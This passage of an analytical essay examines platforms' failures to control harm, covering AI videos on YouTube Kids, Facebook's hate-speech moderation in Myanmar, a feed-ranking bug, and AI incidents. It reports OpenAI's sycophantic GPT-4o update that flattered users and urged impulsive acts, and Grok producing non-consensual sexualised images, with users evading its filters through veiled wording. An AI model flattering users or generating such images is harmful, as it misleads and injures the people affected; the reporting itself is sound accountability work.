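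The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube stopped all five from earning advertising money and blocked them from YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the app after the newspaper pointed them out. YouTube could act against these channels once it had looked at them, but five channels are little evidence of what it could do across the site.

On 1 April 2026, the children's advocacy group Fairplay sent YouTube an open letter from over 200 signatories, more than 135 of them organisations and the rest individual experts. *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they asked YouTube to ban AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids and from the "made for kids" category on the main site. They also asked it to label all AI videos, stop recommending them to anyone under 18, and stop investing in AI videos for children. Google had recently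 invested in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make children's videos.

YouTube replied that it already limited AI-generated videos in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels", and that parents could block channels. It also said that the 15 channels the *Times* had named were not in the app, and that it had removed videos that broke its child-safety rules. YouTube had to remove three videos from the app in February, which suggests that some videos got past the limit. Still, the limit is closer to the approved list that the company declined in 2019 to adopt for all videos.

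Rachel Franz of Fairplay argued that YouTube's removal of 150,000 videos in 2017 proves that it can find and remove such videos at scale, and that it now acts mainly on channels that appear in the press. The comparison is only partly fair, because the videos YouTube removed in 2017 broke its rules, and a nonsensical alphabet song usually breaks none. YouTube usually leaves such songs up because it has chosen not to prohibit them, rather than because it has failed to enforce a rule.

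YouTube requires creators to disclose AI use only when a video looks realistic, and exempts animation, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026). Much of what small children watch is animated. According to Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026), the more visible labels YouTube promised in May would cover only photorealistic videos, and labels for animation would appear deep in the video's description.

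YouTube could reword the rule to cover cartoons, although the *Times* found that creators often ignored the existing rule. Labels would also do little for children who can't read, as the advocates themselves pointed out, so their main use would be to let parents or software filter out the videos.

Withholding payment may be more effective. Fairplay found that the top AI channels aimed at children earned over $4.25 million a year. YouTube says that mass-producing low-quality videos is "not a viable business strategy" on the site, according to The Spokesman-Review. Both could be true if a few channels do well and most earn nothing, but the successful channels probably attract the others. YouTube could also make a single decision about whether to pay an account that posts 4,000 videos, instead of judging each video.

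In July 2026, YouTube made clear that channels that post large numbers of low-quality, repetitive or emotionally manipulative videos cannot earn advertising money, according to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026). It has also closed some channels. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, counts 16, with 4.7 billion views in total, though they may not all have been for children. People who make their own videos but never appear on screen complained that the crackdown was penalising them too, much as makers of family videos had in 2017.

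YouTube still does not let viewers block AI-generated videos altogether. In November, Oisin (2026), in *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, could suggest only partial measures, such as limiting time on YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos. On 4 December, Campbell (2026), in *YouTube is cutting off AI music from subscription revenue*, reported that the company would stop paying for AI music out of subscription revenue but would not ban it. YouTube could try the same with AI videos marked as made for children, but it would first have to require creators to disclose which cartoons are AI-generated.

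## Hate speech in a language the company could not read: Facebook in Myanmar

In Myanmar, Facebook ran a service for millions of people whose posts almost nobody at the company could read. Many of those posts attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. About 700,000 Rohingya fled abroad during a military crackdown that began in 2017. The United Nations accused the army of killings, mass rape and arson, which the government denied.

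### A country that came online through Facebook

The most detailed account of Facebook's role is Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In 2012, only 1.1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. The next year, the government let foreign phone companies in, and the price of a SIM card fell from over $200 to as little as $2. By 2016, nearly half the population had a mobile subscription. The phone companies let customers use Facebook without paying for data, and many people used no other site.

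The head of one phone company, Telenor Myanmar, said that free access to Facebook had been entirely his firm's idea. But Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced a plan in August 2013 to bring billions of people in poorer countries online, so the company wanted users like those in Myanmar. It also decided how many people to hire to read what they wrote.

In Myanmar, neither users' reports nor Facebook's own software worked as a way of finding hateful posts.

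### Reports in English, and almost nobody to read them

People could post in Burmese, but the form for reporting a post was in English, which most of them did not speak. The form was also easy to use incorrectly. One post, which people shared 229 times, showed a photograph of an aid worker and called him a traitor to the nation. Somebody reported it, and Facebook replied that the photo broke no rules. Activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the user had reported the photo but not the words above it.

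Facebook later added a Burmese interface, but reports remained rare. Su (2018), in *Update on Myanmar*, gave several reasons, including users' unfamiliarity with the rules and a font problem that kept over 90% of phones in the country from properly displaying the company's instructions.

The reports that did arrive went to very few people. In 2014, Facebook had one reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. It also used an outsourcing centre in Manila run by the consulting firm Accenture, where English speakers handled posts from Myanmar. A former worker there told Reuters that when staff came across possible hate speech they could not read, they said so and left the decision to Facebook.

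| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 | 7.3 million | 3.7 million |
| Later in 2015 | About 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | About 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | About 20 million | 202,000 |

Both rows for 2015 use the same figure for users, so the first ratio is rough. Victoire Rio of the Myanmar Tech Accountability Network told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, for their Frontier Myanmar article *On social media, cleaning up isn't easy*, that Facebook averaged one reviewer for every 115,000 users worldwide. To match that average in Myanmar, Facebook would have needed about 174 reviewers. Even after a year of hiring, Myanmar had fewer reviewers per user than Facebook's worldwide average, although the country had just seen mass ethnic violence.

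Former reviewers said they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, which allows less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Facebook said it set no quota. The reviewers worked through a queue of mostly users' reports and did not search for hate speech themselves, so a post that nobody reported could stay up for years.

### One word, several spellings

Software could have searched for such posts, but most Burmese text was in a form that made searching unreliable. A computer stores text as a row of numbers, one for each letter or sign. Unicode, the international standard, gives each Burmese sign one number and fixes the order of the signs, so that a vowel always follows its consonant. Most people in Myanmar instead used Zawgyi, a font released in the 2000s. It uses the same range of numbers as Unicode but gives many of them different meanings, and it does not fix the order. *Why we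 should stop Zawgyi in its tracks* (Watkins, 2016) reports that people liked Zawgyi because it looked good, was easy to type from left to right, and was what everyone else used.

The start of the country's name shows the difference. It contains a sign that wraps around the letter *m*. Unicode stores this sign after the *m*, while Zawgyi stores it before the *m* and under another number:

| Encoding | Numbers stored (in base 16) |
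|---|---|
| Unicode | 1019 103C 1014 103A 1019 102C |
| Zawgyi | 103B 1019 1014 1039 1019 102C |

A reader with the right font for each row sees the same letters, but the two rows differ in three of six places, so a program that searches for the first will not find the second. *Fixing Burmese* (Carr, Hoffman and Swartz, 2018) reports that in mid-2017, a Google search for the country's name returned about 3 million results if the user typed it in Unicode and 100,000 in Zawgyi.

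A filter built for Zawgyi would not have solved the problem, because Zawgyi can store the same word in more than one way. In one example from Aung Kham's *Zawgyi and Unicode in Myanmar* (2014), a word has two small marks under the letter *m*. A user can type either mark first, which produces 1019 103D 102F or 1019 102F 103D. The two versions look the same on screen, but Google gave different results for them. Facebook's engineers compared the problem to CAT and CTA reading the same. Fonts like Zawgyi also have as many as eight code numbers for the sign that wraps around a letter, according to the Unicode Consortium's guide *Myanmar*.

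Suppose an insult contains three signs, each of which Zawgyi can store in two ways. A filter then needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 Zawgyi entries for that word, plus one for Unicode. If it lacks any of these entries, it misses everyone who types the word that way, even though they aren't trying to evade it.

The remedy is to convert all text to Unicode before searching it. Because both systems use the same numbers, a program has to infer which one the writer used. Google's program does this by examining neighbouring numbers, since some pairs are common in Zawgyi but rare in Unicode. It is very accurate on long passages but less reliable on a comment of a few letters. Google first released the program in *Myanmar Tools* (2017). According to *Integrating autoconversion*, a Facebook engineering post from September 2019, Facebook had adopted it about a year earlier to convert posts before running its classifiers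 on them.

Facebook was right that Zawgyi made automatic detection harder. But Watkins told an audience in Yangon in August 2016 that conversion was relatively easy, so solving the problem did not depend on later research. Zawgyi also did little to stop human readers, since a Burmese speaker with a suitable phone could easily read a Zawgyi post.

### Software with too few examples

Converted text was still hard to classify. Burmese does not use spaces to separate words, so a program must first work out where each word ends. It also needs labelled examples to learn from, and few existed. In 2023, *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* still presented its Burmese classifiers as an early look at the task.

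Facebook's translation tool could badly mistranslate Burmese. In August 2017, a user wrote a post that used a slur for Muslims and urged people to kill every one they saw in Myanmar. The tool's English translation was "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook told Reuters that it used a different system to detect hate speech, so the mistake doesn't show how well that system worked. But an English-speaking reviewer who relied on the translation would have seen nothing wrong with the post.

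Facebook also tried banning the slur. In 2017, its software removed every mention in Burmese and English, according to Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon. The word was originally a neutral term for foreigners, and people need to use it when they complain about abuse. In October 2018, Facebook took down a news agency's page for nearly ten hours after the agency posted photographs of a rally by Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches. The agency blamed automatic detection of banned names and faces. A Burmese-speaking reviewer could probably have recognized the post as news within seconds.

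The ban on the slur is also a reason to be careful with the argument about Zawgyi. If Facebook's software could find the word often enough for users to notice it disappearing, text matching must have worked to some extent.

### Warnings from 2013

Local groups told Facebook about the problem long before 2017. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook paid for but did not edit, dates their first concerns to 2012, when riots between Buddhists and Rohingya killed at least 80 people.

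In November 2013, Aela Callan, a film-maker researching hate speech in Myanmar, met a Facebook vice-president at the company's headquarters. He put her in touch with staff who worked on expanding internet access and on relations with charities. She told Reuters that none of them could deal with the actual problem. During 2014, the researcher Matt Schissler sent employees specific examples, including a page whose title was a promise of genocide against Muslims, which Facebook removed.

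In July 2014, a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere. Two men died in the riots that followed in Mandalay, and the government briefly blocked the site. The government then began sending posts to Facebook to check. Chris Tun, a consultant who had put the two in contact, recalled, "We had to translate it into English for them."

Schissler gave a talk at Facebook's headquarters in March 2015, and the entrepreneur David Madden gave one there in May. About a dozen employees attended each. Madden showed them a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the Buddhist politician who later led the government, in a Muslim headscarf. He and his colleagues in Yangon contacted the company dozens more times over the following years.

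Local groups also did some of Facebook's moderation. In early 2018, Zuckerberg said in an interview that the company's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages the previous September. Six organisations in Myanmar replied that they had reported the messages themselves and believed he was referring to their work. Zuckerberg apologised.

In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, the head of the United Nations fact-finding mission, said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar, where social media meant Facebook (Miles, 2018, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*). A separate UN body that collects evidence for trials later examined 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from the second half of 2017. It concluded in 2024 that coordinated campaigns on Facebook were part of a strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya.

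These findings make it hard to treat the posts as mere talk, but they don't show how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. BSR wrote that the link between posts and violence was not fully understood. *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), published on the law blog Opinio Juris, criticized BSR's study for sidestepping difficult questions the UN mission had raised. That is a reasonable criticism of a study Facebook paid for, but the uncertainty is real, because an army that plans to expel a minority can do so without Facebook.

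Facebook accepted much of the criticism. Su wrote in August 2018 that the company had been "too slow" to prevent misinformation and hate. In *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) agreed with BSR that Facebook had not done enough before that year.

### What changed when Facebook spent money

In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook's own systems and staff found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before users reported it. The company set up a dedicated team early in 2018 and hired dozens of reviewers. The share rose to 52% in the second quarter and 63% in the third, when Facebook itself found about 40,000 of the roughly 64,000 items it acted on.

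Like Facebook's worldwide figures, this share leaves out everything the company missed. Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Muslims still up in August 2018, some of them six years old. Rio also noticed more mistaken removals in the third quarter. Proactive detection clearly rose, but nobody outside the company can say how much hate speech fell.

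If the engineers' "about a year ago" is accurate, the rise from 13% to 52% came before Facebook began converting Zawgyi text for its classifiers, so the company could find far more hate speech without first solving the encoding problem. Su credited the gain to both technology and people.

The reviewers were also cheap for a company of Facebook's size. Accenture's reviewers in Kuala Lumpur earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. At the higher figure, 100 reviewers would have cost $1.2 million a year in wages, less than 0.01% of Facebook's 2017 net income of $15.9 billion. Accenture's fees, managers and engineers would have added to that, but even ten times as much would have been less than 0.1% of net income.

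### Was Facebook unable to stop it?

When rumours started a riot in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook had one person who could read Burmese posts. It had no classifier ready, and finding and training more reviewers would have taken time, so it could not have judged thousands of posts that week.

Facebook could have hired Burmese-speaking reviewers earlier, and nothing in the record suggests that they were impossible to find. Around 2015, the company found enough volunteers to help translate its menus. Once it decided to hire reviewers seriously, their number rose from about 60 to 99 between June and November 2018. Most worked in Malaysia and Ireland, so they did not have to live in Myanmar, where the government might have put pressure on them.

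Facebook's best defence is that it had to guess where trouble would come. It operated in more than 150 countries, and Myanmar's online population grew faster than almost anyone expected. Some people BSR interviewed thought the country's politics mattered more than the website, and one said "the context is the problem". Even with a few more reviewers, Facebook might have struggled against organised campaigns that used fake accounts.

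This argument works reasonably well for 2012 and 2013. It gets weaker with each warning, and by the middle of 2015 Facebook employees had heard two presentations about Myanmar at headquarters. Burmese-speaking reviewers would not have caught everything, but they were a simple way to reduce the harm, and Facebook used very few of them for almost three years. In an hour, a single reviewer could have removed a page whose title called for genocide.

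Whether Facebook tolerated the harm depends on why it did so little. If executives considered hiring more reviewers and decided that Myanmar was not worth the money, the definition fits. But the public evidence does not include such a decision. It is equally consistent with another explanation, that the employees who heard the warnings could not hire anyone and those who could did not pay attention. The two would have looked the same to people in Myanmar, and in both cases Facebook could not read the posts because it had taken on millions of users without hiring enough people who could read their language.

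Facebook could also have closed its service in Myanmar, but even its critics did not want that. One activist told BSR, "We are not in the delete-Facebook camp". Activists relied on the site to organise peaceful protests, and a shutdown would have cut many people off from most of what they used the internet for. The critics mainly wanted Facebook to enforce its existing rules.

### Tests since 2021

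Later evidence suggests that Facebook improved but still could not rely on its systems in Burmese. In 2021, the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. According to The Verge's report on them, Facebook lacked misinformation classifiers for Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia, though it had rated all three among the countries at highest risk. Misinformation is a different category from hate speech, but false rumours had helped to start the Mandalay riots.

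In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that explicitly called for violence against the Rohingya. Facebook approved all eight, and the group withdrew them before anyone saw them. Eight advertisements are too few to estimate an error rate, but advertisements should be easier to control than posts because the company checks each one before it runs.

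The most detailed test is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the organisation found 232 public Facebook posts that it judged serious enough for international human rights law to permit or require restricting them. More than half were about the Rohingya. The researchers watched each post for a month without intervening, reported those still online, and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

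| Stage | Posts still up | Share of the 232 |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | 100 | 43% |
| After reports | 97 | 42% |
| After appeals | 84 | 36% |

More than half of the posts disappeared without the researchers' help, a big improvement on 2018, when Reuters found that most of its examples had stayed online. But Facebook accepted only three of 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered eight.

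Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Accepted reports showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that Facebook may have closed some cases automatically at a deadline, without assessing them. It also mentions innocent explanations, such as batch processing, and cannot tell which is right.

The sample has several limits. The researchers found posts through keyword searches, recommendations and tips, so the 232 do not represent all hate speech in Myanmar. They could not tell whether Facebook or the author had removed a post. They also missed anything Facebook removed before they found it, which probably makes its software look worse than it was. The 100 reported posts were those still online after a month, so they may include many borderline cases. About three-quarters of the sample contained slurs or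 mockery, while only about 1% called for imminent violence. The researchers had reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out.

A careful reviewer might therefore have allowed some of the 84 posts under Facebook's rules. It seems less likely that one would have allowed almost all of them, since the company says its rules draw on the same international standards and in some ways go further.

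### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would aim for "more speech and fewer mistakes". Automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most severe violations. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting.

Human Rights Myanmar compares Meta's worldwide figures for Facebook before and after the change:

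| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share Facebook found before a report | 95% | 66–74% |
| Deletions for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share Facebook found before a report | 98% | 71–81% |

Deletions for hateful conduct fell by about 80%, and those for violence and incitement by almost 90%. These declines alone do not show that people saw more hate. Meta wanted to make fewer wrongful removals, and part of the decline must have been due to its making fewer of them. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, so in 2025 it allowed some posts that it would have deleted in 2024.

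Meta does not publish these figures by country, so nobody outside the company can say what happened in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar says it cannot show that the change caused what it observed. All its monitoring took place after the announcement, so it has no earlier sample for comparison.

But relying on users to report posts makes sense only where reporting works. In Myanmar, reporting had been the weakest part of the system since 2013, and in this test it led to the removal of three posts out of 100. A policy that does little damage in English, where many users know how to report posts and many reviewers can read the reports, could do much more damage in Burmese. Meta has not published an assessment of that risk for Myanmar.

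### Languages with even fewer readers

Some languages in Myanmar are served worse than Burmese. People there speak more than 100 languages, and Zawgyi uses numbers that Unicode had reserved for several of them, including Mon and Shan, which has about 3.2 million speakers. Carr and colleagues describe how Google's older software often misidentified text in these languages as Zawgyi and garbled it by converting it. In 2018, Facebook said it could review content in languages of Myanmar other than Burmese, but local technology groups doubted this.

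The encoding problem has since shrunk, and a company can no longer give Zawgyi as a major reason for missing new posts. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), a study of language software for Burmese, reports that moving users to Unicode took a large community effort and that some older text remains in other encodings.

Cost remains one reason companies neglect small languages, because much of the work does not shrink with the number of speakers. A classifier needs thousands of labelled examples whether a language has two million users or two hundred million, and each language needs someone on duty at all hours to read urgent reports. In the Twitter study described earlier, preventing most engagement with hate took about six times as much of the company's revenue for all eight languages as for English alone. A company that ranks languages by advertising revenue will usually leave the small ones until last,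 even if some of their speakers are in much greater danger.

Ethiopia is a fair test of what Facebook learned from Myanmar, because it also had ethnic violence and a language few of the company's staff could read. In June 2022, during a civil war there, Global Witness and the legal group Foxglove submitted 12 advertisements in Amharic containing violent hate speech, and Facebook approved them all. When the groups told the company, it acknowledged that it should not have approved them. The groups then submitted two more, which Facebook approved within hours.

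## Faults that engineers could see but not locate or repair

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers saw on their charts that posts the software should have ranked lower were gaining views instead. They had the code and the servers but did not find and fix the cause until March 2022. In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook missed much of the harm because it employed too few people who could read the posts.

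### Why a fault can hide from its owner

Engineers often look for a fault by elimination. If one of 1,000 changes has broken a program, they can undo half of them and check whether the fault remains. That shows which half contains the bad change, and ten rounds of halving will find it. But the method works only if the fault is present every time they check. An intermittent fault may happen to disappear just after they undo 500 harmless changes, and they will then search the wrong half. The method also fails if the cause isn't among the changes they are testing. Knight Capital's staff removed the newest code and made matters worse, because the faulty function had been on the servers for years.

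A large site also passes each post through many models that feed into one another. Each model may work as intended while the combination does not, so testing the models separately finds no fault.

Trained models are harder still to repair. A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the examples. The same weights may help it recognise a gorilla, a dark coat and a face in poor light, so an engineer who finds a wrong answer has no single line of code to correct. Retraining on more examples changes many weights at once and may cause new mistakes elsewhere.

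Repair is much easier when the fault lies in text that a person wrote. In February 2025, users noticed that the written instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, according to Fortune (2025).

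### Facebook's ranking failure

Facebook's News Feed ranks posts by scores from its software. The company lowers the scores of some posts that it doesn't delete, such as those from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly caught sharing falsehoods. Suppose a false story scores 80 and a friend's holiday photo scores 60. Halving the story's score would put the photo first, but if this demotion fails, the story stays first and looks like any other popular story on a chart of views.

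The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) drew on an internal report about a fault in Facebook's feed. In October 2021, misinformation surged in the feed, and views of posts from repeat offenders rose by as much as 30% worldwide. Engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. During this period, the software also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media, which Facebook had recently promised to stop recommending because of the invasion of Ukraine.

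The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years, so an engineer who began by checking the changes made in autumn 2021 would not have found it there.

The engineers called the episode a "massive ranking failure" and estimated that it had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risk. Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, according to TechHQ. Most posts are not eligible for demotion, and Facebook's fact-checking labels and deletions had kept working.

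Both descriptions may be accurate. If repeat offenders normally drew 1% of views, a 30% rise would take them to 1.3%. That is a small change in the whole feed but a large one for the accounts Facebook was trying to restrain. Osborne gave no count of the extra views, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the bug did.

One bug that engineers eventually fixed is weak evidence for the claim in the title of Carpenter (2022), *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's team for protecting elections, told The Verge that bugs are inevitable in a system this complex. He was more worried that the public might never hear of them, and it learned of this one from a leak.

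Facebook could have stopped the harm crudely by hiding every repeat offender's posts until it found the bug. But those posts broke no rule that called for deletion, so Facebook would have been silencing people because of a fault in its own software. It could also have prepared better by regularly following a few demoted posts through the system to check that they moved down. Like a trading limit, such a check can work without anyone knowing the cause of a fault. Whether it would have caught this bug before October 2021 depends on technical details that Meta did not give.

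### Google removes a word, and Amazon drops a tool

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that Google Photos had filed pictures of him and a friend under "gorillas". Google apologised, but it gave up on repairing the fault and stopped the app from using the label at all. When WIRED tested the app with tens of thousands of animal pictures in 2018, searches for pandas and poodles worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing.

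The block hid the mistake but did not improve the model's ability to tell people from apes. The block was still in place when the *New York Times* tested the app in May 2023, although image recognition had improved greatly in the eight years since Google imposed it. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm. It is unclear whether the company has since lifted the block.

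Google's caution is understandable. On a service this large, even a very rare mistake would keep insulting people, while the block only stops users from searching for their photographs of apes. The block therefore doesn't show that Google still couldn't build a good classifier in 2023, because even a very good one might not have been worth the risk.

Amazon's fault was harder to isolate because it did not depend on one word. According to a 2018 Reuters investigation, an Amazon team began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had found that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

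Engineers made the software neutral towards those terms, but could not guarantee that it would not discriminate through others. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. If 30 ordinary words are each slightly more common on men's CVs, removing the two most obvious leaves 28 that the software can still use. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of this bias and partly because the software often recommended unqualified people.

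Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though Reuters reported that they had looked at its recommendations. In 2022, Vox described an internal Amazon document about a newer program that compared applicants' CVs with those of successful employees. Amazon's developers, assessing their own program, reported no sign that it disadvantaged any group.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering model

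On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered people and, more worryingly, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model flatter users. The company believed the changes had weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

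A fault can be hard to locate when several changes cause it together. Suppose a model scores a candid answer 10 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 4 points towards flattery. Engineers who test the changes one at a time would find the candid answer still ahead by 6 points, but with all three changes the flattering answer would lead by 2. With ten changes, there would be 1,024 combinations to test.

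OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, probably because it flattered them. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the company had no specific test for it. It released the model because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

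By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Unlike Knight's staff, OpenAI stopped the fault before it fully understood what had happened, and it was still investigating when it published its longer account on 2 May.

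Withdrawing the update was a blunt measure, but it disrupted users fairly little. They lost the update's improvements but kept ChatGPT, because OpenAI had an older model ready. Google and Amazon also lost little by their withdrawals. An owner that cannot correct one behaviour can still withdraw the whole product if it runs on the owner's own computers. An owner that has published a model's weights can no longer do this. Whether an owner withdraws a product probably depends on what it would lose.

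### Grok's images of real people

xAI had more to lose, because image-making was helping to bring people to Grok. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that users of X, his social network, could have Grok edit pictures posted there. People soon began asking it to undress women in photographs, and some asked for sexualised images of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted to X in 11 days. PPC Land (2026) reports that 12,995 were sexualised and that 101 probably showed children in a sexualised context. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, that is about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Because the second estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error could put it between about 19,000 and 28,000.

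Gold, in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, cites researchers who found that the trend may have started with makers of adult content asking for pictures of themselves. Users then almost immediately made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented.

xAI responded with four restrictions in January, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026):

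| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against requests for sexualised images of children |
| 9 January | Image generation for paying users only |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X no longer to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing |
| 20 January | Tighter limits on images of real people in revealing clothing, on X and on Grok's website |

The second restriction made abusers easier to identify because subscribers have credit card details on file (Fortune, 2026), but anyone who paid could still use the feature. The third restriction applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

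Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a later test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating pictures and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, it complied with 45 of 55 requests, or 82%. On 27 and 28 January, after the last restriction, it complied with 29 of 43, or 67%, though a difference of this size could be due to chance in such small samples.

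The reporters also found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the images in such large numbers. The restrictions had therefore worked where the images spread fastest, but people could still make them in the chatbot and post them elsewhere.

Later checks found the same weakness. On 9 March, the Dutch charity Offlimits used Grok to make a video of a real person undressing, within days of a letter from the companies' lawyers categorically denying that Grok permitted such images. An NBC News review in April found dozens of sexualised images on X from the previous month, according to NewsX. WIRED found more in June. In a *Guardian* test in October, Grok refused to remove a woman's dress but then offered a "less explicit version" that might show her in underwear, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). The woman was AI-generated, so the test does not show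 how Grok would have treated a photograph of a real person.

### Was xAI unable or unwilling?

At a hearing in Amsterdam, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be punished for what malicious users did (Cyprus Mail, 2026). xAI was surely right that it could not stop all abuse. By June, users were getting past Grok's filters by replacing plain requests with veiled descriptions, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Among xAI's rivals, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests in WIRED's tests, but Google's Gemini made one of the images, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

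Grok usually complied with the Reuters reporters' requests without any tricks, even when they told it outright that the people in the pictures had not agreed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the same or nearly identical requests.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a company can build software that checks whether an image contains a child and makes the model more cautious if it does. Like other filters, this software would slow answers, require more computing and lead to some refusals of harmless requests.

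In the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, former employees and others said that Musk had pressed staff to make Grok more popular and had championed a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. xAI also loosened its limits on sexual material. Its AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals had dozens.

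The company also had plenty of warning. From spring 2025, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to undress people, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about such requests drew more than 27 million views. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children.

Many of these accounts come from anonymous former employees, who may have grievances, and xAI did not answer the newspaper's questions. Poor organisation may also have contributed to the failure, since X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. Musk said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal and that when people tricked Grok, the company fixed the bug immediately. His explanation does not fit the Reuters tests, in which nobody had to trick Grok.

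xAI could also have switched off image editing on X as soon as the flood began, just as OpenAI withdrew its update within days. On the campaign group's estimate, each day of waiting meant about 270,000 more sexualised images. Average daily downloads of Grok's app between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December. The publicity may have caused that rise, and it doesn't prove that xAI kept the feature in order to gain users, but the company was not losing customers as the harm grew.

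The evidence suggests that xAI tolerated the harm from plain requests. It knew of the abuse, and other companies' products showed that a known measure would reduce it. Some disguised requests, however, would probably have got through whatever the company did.

Vergnolle (2026) concludes more harshly in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that xAI, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value, removed its guardrails or never built them. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports, which European law requires, mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

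### When a court demands control

On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop generating sexual images that undress people in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and to stop producing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while the violations continued. Each of the three companies involved faced a fine of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

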